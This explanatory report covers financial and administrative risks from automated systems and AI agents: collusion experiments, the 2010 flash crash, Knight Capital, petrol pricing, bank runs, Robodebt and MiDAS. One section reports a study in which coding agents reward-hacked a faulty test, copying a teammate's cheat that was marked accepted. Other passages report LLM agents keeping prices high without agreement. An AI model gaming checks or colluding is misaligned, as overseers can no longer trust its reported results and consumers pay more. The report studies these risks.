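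In this market each item costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller could gain by changing its price alone if they competed only once. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge 1.92. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. Agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods. Agents whose instructions only repeated the importance of profit charged considerably more, sometimes more than a monopolist would.

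To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose substantially, which is better evidence that concern about price wars raises prices than the agents' own explanations would be. The researchers don't know what in the models' training makes them avoid price wars.

The result held in replications where demand fluctuated, where one product was better than the other, and where the two agents had different instructions. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits, which should make a quick price cut more attractive, had almost no effect. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave the profit-only instructions to the much newer GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price.

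But changing the wording of agents' instructions can nearly remove collusion. In the same paper, GPT-4 agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. Agents whose instructions stressed the savings from low bids often bid well below the item's value, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. Agents whose instructions stressed the chance of winning bid almost the full value and made 0.6%. When an agent told only to pursue profit competed on price with one whose instructions mentioned undercutting, the second charged less and earned more. A shop owner who noticed this would have a reason to change the instructions, although two undercutting agents still charged more than the competitive price.

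Ren and colleagues describe further experiments. In a simulated auction with many buyers and sellers, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, the model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level, so an inspector who checks only that reasoning could miss the problem. These are all laboratory results, and evidence from real markets, such as petrol prices in Germany, is needed to tell whether they matter in practice.

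### Collusion between trading programs

Collusion in financial markets could threaten the stability of society in a way that high kettle prices hardly do, because other institutions need to buy and sell there at informative prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who have private information about an asset's value and trade by reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent to collude. In some settings their profits were almost as high as a full cartel's, as Hall noted in his speech.

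Dou and colleagues identified two mechanisms. In a market with little random noise, the programs learn to respond to suspicious price movements by trading aggressively, which makes it unprofitable for any one of them to start competing, much as with the two shops. In a noisy market, they learn to trade too cautiously. Bad luck can turn a bold trade into a large loss, after which a program may rarely try bold trades again and so never learn that they are usually profitable. If all the programs trade this cautiously, they all earn more than they would by competing.

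The second mechanism involves no punishment, so a regulator who looks for retaliation will not detect it. Both mechanisms make prices less informative and the market less liquid. In a less liquid market, a fund or bank that has to sell quickly pushes prices down further, so collusion could contribute to the instability that Hall fears. The experiment does not test that last step because it has no banks that can fail. It also does not show a program like Flo that profits from making a crash worse.

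Q-learning agents sustained high profits in one simulated market and ran on a fund in another. The ECB study stresses that the coordination it observed differs in kind from collusion. Colluding traders benefit from acting together, while investors who run on a fund that could have survived mostly hurt themselves.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that herd or collude in these experiments still follow their instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether rule-breaking also spreads, specifically reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The study includes 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 16,000 of them used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

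Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% did.

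The label marking the cheat as accepted accounts for part of this effect. When Vaid kept the cheat in the record but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, because they had learned a method that worked. Even when agents saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the tests, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read it.

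The automated check had the authority to mark work as accepted for everyone who read the record, and nobody reviewed its verdicts first, so a single wrong one could change how the whole team worked. Something similar might happen in a benefits office whose agents consult a shared file of approved claims, although nobody has run that experiment.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents worked honestly. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

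Some of this cheating did not spread from the planted cheat. At first only six agents in each network could see it, but about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated. A separate experiment suggests an explanation. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated without having seen anyone else do so. The spread also depended heavily on the task. Networks that worked on a different problem had no cheating in 3,055 submissions.

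Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in 70% of cases, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty record. Switching to a new agent therefore removed most of the effect.

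Warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating if they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This shows that agents working together don't inevitably copy cheats. It doesn't settle which company's models are safer, because in another study Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

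The agents were in an unusual position because honest work could never pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them involved programming. It is unknown how often a first cheat appears among deployed agents, or whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread as easily.

### Agents that herd less than people

The best-known experiment on herding is evidence against Hall's hypothesis. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier traders did. Hansen and Lee define herding more narrowly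 than this report does, as following the crowd regardless of one's own signal.

In one version of the game, following the signal is always the best choice. The AI agents followed it in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, where herding can be profitable, the figures were 97% and 51%. The agents traded regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the agents did this, they traded against the crowd.

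This independence comes partly from a mistake in reasoning, because the agents often overlook the information in other traders' purchases. The price starts at 50, and in the first version it rises to about 84 after two traders have bought. A third trader with a good signal should then value the asset at about 93 and buy, because the earlier purchases suggest that the others had good signals too. But in nearly two thirds of their explanations, the agents worked out the value from their own signal alone. That gives 70, so an agent with a good signal would sell at 84.

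A bank would probably correct the agents' mistake of not herding when herding is profitable. Hansen and Lee corrected it by telling the agents when herding was the profitable choice. In the version of the game where herding can be profitable, this raised the rate of herding from 0% to 47% of decisions, and average earnings from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The low rate of herding was therefore due as much to the instructions as to the models, and any firm that wants higher profits has a reason to change the instructions.

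In another variation, the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual association. A quarter of all decisions were then plain errors, such as buying on bad news. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. If many firms had relied on Claude 3.5, their agents would all have made the same mistake at the same time, even without copying one another.

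*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a different classic experiment, in which people trade an asset whose true value they can work out but still tend to produce bubbles and crashes. Some markets contained copies of a single language model and others contained a mixture of models. Large bubbles did not reliably appear in either. The models also varied less in their trading strategies than people do. That probably helps while the models are right about the asset's value, but it leaves fewer traders to take the other side when they are wrong.

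### How closely the experiments resemble real use

Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, which made independent decisions possible, but deployed agents will often read the same news. The 25,000 savings agents all saw the same disclosure of losses, and none had to ignore its own information to withdraw, so they did not herd under Hansen and Lee's definition, even though they emptied the bank. The experiment provides good evidence about imitation but little about agents that react alike to the same facts, which is the main danger in Val's case.

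The pricing experiments, by contrast, probably overstate the risk of collusion. Two sellers have an unusually good opportunity to collude when they compete for 300 periods, no one else enters the market, and each can see all the other's prices. With twenty sellers, a price war is a weaker threat because each has less to lose from it and it is harder to tell who started it. However, *Institutional AI* reports earlier work in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating, so the problem is not limited to a single product.

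Incentives are harder to reproduce. Hansen and Lee made the game's currency worthless in one variation and worth a million pounds a unit in another, and the agents traded much as before, although the change in value would surely matter to a human trader. Telling an agent to act like a typical human, partly driven by greed and fear, also made little difference. In deployment, the firm is the one with the incentive, and it can respond by rewriting the prompt, replacing the model or giving the agent more money to trade. Experiments that hold the instructions fixed leave out this response. The omission matters because the experiments on pricing and herding show that a few sentences in the instructions can change agents' behavior a lot.

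A further weakness of simulations that use language models to play the human traders is that the models may not behave like people. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) had such agents trade S&P 500 shares for a simulated year and found that their switches between trading styles only partly matched theories of how investors behave. This result is a reason for caution about any simulated market meant to show how people and AI agents would affect each other.

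Measurements from live markets would help most, but there have been few opportunities to make them. In April 2026 the Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Ren and colleagues note that economists already have suitable measures, such as the correlation between different agents' holdings, but found no study that had applied them to AI agents trading in a live market. A supervisor who could see those holdings across firms could check directly whether the agents were moving together, rather than guess from a simulation.

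## What has been observed in automated markets

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This "flash crash" is the best-documented case of automated decisions spreading harm through a market, because regulators could later examine trading records from many firms together. The programs followed fixed rules and were far simpler than today's AI agents, but they could buy and sell without anyone reviewing each order. Central banks now worry about giving AI agents the same authority.

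### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at the US regulators for shares (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC) reconstructed the day of the flash crash in a joint report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and buyers were becoming scarce. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

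At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The joint report does not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed.

The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. On a calm day this is a reasonable rule, since heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, using manual trading together with programs that also factored in price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

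High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and seldom hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. As a group they rarely held more than three or four thousand. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Their rapid trading added to the volume, and the sell program responded by selling faster.

In a hypothetical example, 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program therefore sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, even though no more investors want to keep them. In the actual event, the price fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and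 the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and soon after trading resumed the price began to rise. The sell program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was recovering.

By then the fall in prices had spread to the stock market. Firms that profit from small gaps between the prices of futures and the underlying shares bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares, or funds that hold shares, which pushed those prices down too. Many other firms normally stand ready to buy or sell shares at any moment. Their systems paused automatically after extreme price movements, and staff had to work out whether the prices were data errors or reflected a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some of these firms returned with less attractive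 prices, and a significant number withdrew completely.

It was sensible for any one firm to stop and check, but so many stopped at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post because they have to quote a price. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled these trades after the close. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

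A five-second pause across the whole E-mini market helped, while separate pauses at individual firms made the second half of the crash worse. The firms' safeguards worked as designed, but each protected only the firm using it.

### How much the sell program mattered

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour during the crash, using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The traders did not hold large positions for long during the crash, just as they had not on ordinary days, when nobody needed them to.

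An engineer who inspected these programs or the sell program would have found no malfunction. In *Crash Cart*, a response to the joint report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". This agrees with Critch and Russell, who classify the crash as diffusion of responsibility.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some in the industry did not accept the regulators' account. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement in which Waddell & Reed argued that its selling could not have been driving the price down, because the E-mini had risen during its trade. The price did rise in the last few minutes of the trade, but the sell program had already sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while the price was falling.

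According to the joint report, longer-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts on balance between 2:32 and 2:45, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000 contracts, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, slightly less than the buyers took. This subtraction is crude, because some buyers probably came in only after the price had dropped, but it suggests that a slower sale might have prevented this particular crash.

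By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, that would make the crash partly an accident, since a single trader taking more care could have lowered the risk considerably. But that care wouldn't have made the market safe, because the fast traders' small holdings, the links between futures and shares, and the firms' uncoordinated pauses would still have been there when the next large order arrived on a bad day.

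### The spoofing case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010 his program had kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market for over two hours. The program moved the orders more than 19,000 times to keep them close enough to the market price to be visible but too far from it to be filled. At times they made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. He switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

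Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His part in the crash remains unsettled. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, analysed the market's order data and concluded that the conditions that day, together with a large sell order executed disruptively, were enough to cause the crash. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused it. He had also spoofed on many other days, and no crash followed.

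This is good evidence that one man did not crash the market alone, but weaker evidence that he did not contribute. In a market with few buyers, the appearance of many sellers could well have put off some of the buyers who remained, and we cannot test what would have happened that afternoon without him.

The spoofing was misuse whether or not it contributed to the crash, because Sarao meant to deceive. Like the forged report of a bank's losses, it worked through other people's systems, which had the authority to act on order book data. If Aldrich and colleagues are right, removing him would have changed very little. If the prosecutors were right, it would have helped, but the mutual fund's program would still have sold without regard to price. Prosecuting Sarao could punish him and deter other spoofers, but the other causes involved no crime to prosecute.

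### Knight Capital: a failure that stayed in one firm

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had a software failure on 1 August 2012. A technician had missed one server when installing new code on the eight that sent the firm's orders to the exchanges. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the server began sending orders and did not stop when they had been filled.

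According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers faulty as well.

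The market kept working, although in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. The S&P 500 ended the day only about 0.3% lower, and brokers who normally sent their customers' orders to Knight sent them to its competitors instead. Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million to keep the firm in business, and a rival later took it over.

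Knight's failure stayed within one firm, whereas two years earlier a program that did exactly what its owner asked had disrupted the whole market. One reason for the difference is that Knight's losses were largely other traders' gains. Its faulty system tended to buy at high prices and sell at low ones, so the firms on the other side had good reason to keep trading with it. In 2010, the falling price led other systems to sell or withdraw, and each one that did made the problem worse for the rest. In the contagion model, *R* is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. It was close to zero for Knight and apparently above 1 for a few minutes in 2010.

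The loss was also contained because Knight had enough capital to absorb most of it, and investors were willing to cover much of the rest. This was partly luck. If the fault had run until the afternoon, or if several firms had installed the same code from one supplier, the losses could have fallen on firms that Knight owed money.

Knight's failure is also the kind that ordinary checks can catch. A second technician might have noticed the missed server, and a limit on the total value of orders would have stopped the trading early. Similar checks on the high-frequency traders' programs in 2010 would have found nothing to correct.

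### Petrol stations and slow harm

Automated decisions can also harm the public for years without a crash. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for petrol and what it pays for it.

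German stations must report their price changes to a central database, but not what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from the prices. They looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time, for example by changing prices more often and responding faster to a rival's changes.

Comparing these stations with others could be misleading, because an owner might buy the software when they already expect business to improve. The researchers therefore used the decisions of the big petrol brands. If a brand's head office promotes the software across its chain, a station becomes more likely to adopt it for reasons that have little to do with local market conditions.

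Margins at stations that adopted the software rose by about 9% on average, but only where the station had a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins barely changed if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. If a station made 8 cents on a litre of petrol, a 28% increase would add just over 2 cents, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice.

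If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. This is consistent with the software weakening competition, as happened in the simulated markets where pricing programs learned to avoid price wars. The timing also fits, because margins started to rise only about a year after both competing stations had adopted the software, which would have given the programs time to learn.

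The study doesn't show how the programs reached higher prices, because the researchers could not see the code. The programs may have learned to punish rivals' price cuts, or their designers may have limited how readily they cut prices. Some stations that seemed to have adopted the software may instead have hired a more active manager. But misclassifying those stations would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one that appears only when both stations change.

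Petrol remained available throughout, so by the definition used here this is harm to drivers rather than to stability. But it weakens the case for relying on incident reports, because nobody had an incident to report. Finding the harm took a public database of prices and fairly elaborate statistics.

### How fast people can empty a bank

People caused the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. On 8 March the bank, whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Investors told the companies they had funded to withdraw their money. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, nearly a quarter of the bank's deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. Signature Bank failed two days later, and the government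 guaranteed all deposits at both banks.

By comparison, customers took about ten days to withdraw $17 billion during the run on Washington Mutual in September 2008. Online banking and group messages had made runs much faster before AI agents could move deposits.

In the hypothetical mass withdrawal, 25,000 savings agents took only 12.5% of the bank's deposits, about half the share that Silicon Valley Bank lost in a day. People can therefore withdraw more than enough to bring down a bank without AI agents. But the agents took eight minutes instead of a day, so supervisors would not have the night that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had to prepare for its closure.

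In a speech on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's review of that failure, warned that agents could detect "yield differentials or stability signals" and move money at once. He said runs could then unfold in minutes and overwhelm both the bank and its regulators (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*).

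Agents could also change which depositors take part in a bank run. More than 90% of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above the limit for deposit insurance, so its customers had an unusually strong reason to withdraw it. Savers whose deposits are fully insured mostly stay, even at a weak bank, but they may still want a better interest rate. An agent that looks for one every night might move insured savings that the owner would have left alone for years. If thousands of agents responded to the same rate change, a bank could lose deposits quickly even if nobody doubted its safety.

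So far this is only a warning. Such runs are unlikely for now because depositors are slow to move their money, but an agent with permission to move it for them would remove that delay.

### The position in 2026

Barr also said in his speech that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts when the banks could not verify who had sent the agents, whether the customers had consented, or whether the actions matched the customers' instructions. He did not name the banks, and the quoted passages do not give the number of attempts or how many succeeded.

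The headline of Charles's article goes further than this. A customer may have given consent even if the bank can't verify it, so some of these agents may have been doing exactly what their owners wanted. The banks' uncertainty is still a problem, because a bank that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's must either block both or admit both. According to Business Quarter, some financial institutions have restricted outside automated access to accounts.

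Agents can also pay through channels that banks don't control. Charles reports over 138 million transactions by AI bots through a payment protocol of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Agents with the authority to pay therefore already exist, though the number of transactions doesn't measure how much money was involved.

In financial trading, AI appears to have much less authority. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise describes AI helping with research, coding and surveillance rather than trading fully autonomously. One reason it gives for firms holding back is that they find it hard to predict what an AI system will do, and to test and limit one in a market where conditions change quickly. In November, Barr said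 that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes.

Breeden is concerned that if this changes, agents that respond in similar ways to the same trigger could make prices swing further in a crisis, and further still if the agents have drifted from their original goals. Barr said this similarity could arise if traders rely on a handful of models trained on overlapping data.

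According to the July report, firms may rely on AI more directly for trading decisions if it starts to beat their existing models in tests. Each firm would probably make that decision separately, based on its own results. The mutual fund company in 2010 also chose its program for its own purposes, and could not see how thousands of other programs would react to it.

The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats the danger as more immediate. It refers to recent incidents that show how hard it is to control agents, both singly and in interacting groups, and warns that common technologies and providers are making financial firms more interconnected. At a workshop recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can make firms fail together even where their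 models differ. For example, two banks might run different agents on the same cloud service.

Shared suppliers have already caused widespread disruption without AI making any decision. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks, airlines and hospitals. Breeden cites the incident as an example of how an urgent software fix can itself cause disruption.

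Her most immediate worry in June was cyberattacks, not trading agents, because AI helps attackers find weaknesses in software. The July report describes the risks from agents in payments and trading as less immediate and in some cases more speculative. An AI-assisted attack that stopped a payment system would harm stability, but it would be misuse by the attacker, and taking authority away from the banks' own agents would do little to prevent it.

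Borrowing by AI companies is a separate risk. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. If the investments they fund disappoint, lenders could lose heavily even if no AI system made a financial decision. News coverage often groups all three risks under one headline about AI and financial stability, so the table separates them.

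| Event or concern | Status in November 2026 | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try to act in retail accounts without verifiable consent | Observed, according to Barr | AI decisions, and possibly misuse |
| Agents empty a bank within minutes | Warning | AI decisions |
| Trading agents react alike and deepen a fall in prices | Warning | AI decisions |
| A faulty update to shared software disrupts many firms | Observed in 2024 | Common failure without AI decisions |
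| Attackers use AI to disrupt many financial firms at once | Warning | Misuse |
| Changing expectations about AI companies' earnings make markets volatile | Observed | Investment in AI companies |

Herding was easy to find in 2026. The November report notes that many government bond markets depend on hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies, and that funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields when they cut their borrowing. It doesn't attribute this to AI agents. If agents do start to move markets, their effect will be hard to measure because many hedge funds already trade in similar ways.

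### Whether AI agents have disrupted a market

On the evidence to November 2026, AI agents have not caused a market-wide disruption. Breeden, Barr and the Bank of England say AI agents could disrupt markets, but none of these sources attributes a market-wide disruption to them. The 2010 crash involved automated programs, not AI agents.

This is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers their use in systemically important functions still limited, so few problems would be expected so far even if agents would be dangerous at scale. A market can also run well for years on rules that fail in a single afternoon of stress. The mutual fund company's program was dangerous because of when it ran, and an identical sale on a calm day might have gone unnoticed.

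Finding the cause of a disruption also takes time. The CFTC's listing *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May 2010 and the main findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. The charges against Sarao took almost five years. In both cases investigators had records showing which account had placed each order. In a market with AI agents, they would also need to know whether a person or an AI system had made the decision, whom the system represented and what it was allowed to do. Banks that cannot establish this for a single retail account today could not establish it for a whole market.

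## Case reports from automated public administration

Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have left detailed records of three government systems that wrongly accused people of owing money. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS calculated debts by averaging people's income. In the Netherlands, software helped choose which parents the tax office investigated, but officials caused most of the harm. All three systems were far simpler than today's AI agents, but they are useful evidence because the records cover years, including the appeals, repayments and political consequences, whereas the flash crash was over in minutes.

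### Robodebt

From about 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the main inquiry, notes that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match, the person received a letter asking for an explanation. If the person didn't give an adequate one, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

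Before Robodebt, an official normally investigated the mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the person who received the letter had to investigate it instead, and might have to find payslips from five years earlier.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports no income. Over the year she earns 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The table uses invented benefit rules, under which she receives A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

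| Per fortnight | Half-year in work | Half-year out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she receives | None | A$550 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged income | A$100 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The apparent debt over 13 fortnights is A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The same averaging implies that the office underpaid her by A$100 in every fortnight she worked, but she made no claim for those fortnights, so nothing offsets the debt. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

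Few people on benefits have such steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Australia's tax year starts in July. A student who finishes a course in December and starts work in January therefore has half a year of benefits and half a year of wages in the same tax year, as in the example.

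According to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, the Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department was supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the markers identifying them on their files often lapsed.

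Anyone could find the error with a calculator, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging when individuals appealed, but each decision cancelled only that person's debt, and the department kept pursuing everyone else's. In November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging.

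A new government set up the royal commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, in 2022. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface to the commission's report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal.

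In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, Australia's largest in a class action. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, most of which is probably debts it had to cancel or refund rather than compensation. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax. Attempts to establish individual responsibility also took years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission, appeared more than six years after the scheme stopped using averaging alone.

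### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar mistake with averages, but used the result to accuse people of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, MiDAS, could take a case from first suspicion to collecting the money without any human involvement. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* sets out the steps:

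1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers had paid with what a claimant had reported.
2. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply came in time, it recorded fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
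5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it sent requests to intercept her tax refunds. If these didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no means of determining it. The system also created some of the discrepancies itself. As the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in another opinion, MiDAS spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over every week, including weeks in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. If she earned $5,200 in the first month and then lost her job, MiDAS would record $400 of income in each of the 13 weeks.

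CSG, a consulting company, had advised Michigan to let the software only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. But CSG also recommended averaging for some cases, and it urged the agency to change its culture. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh, and this reluctance was a useful human check.

Kristen Mendyk's case shows how little review there could be. MiDAS sent a questionnaire and its findings to her old address, and changed the status of her cases within seconds, between 8 pm and 1 am. It then seized her tax refunds and garnished her wages, taking $5,983.71 in all. Mendyk did have a duty to keep her address up to date, and she accepted that she had mistakenly reported the wrong income. But an examiner could have asked her about that mistake before the agency treated it as fraud.

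*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes the agency's final review of fraud findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000, or 70% of the findings it reviewed.

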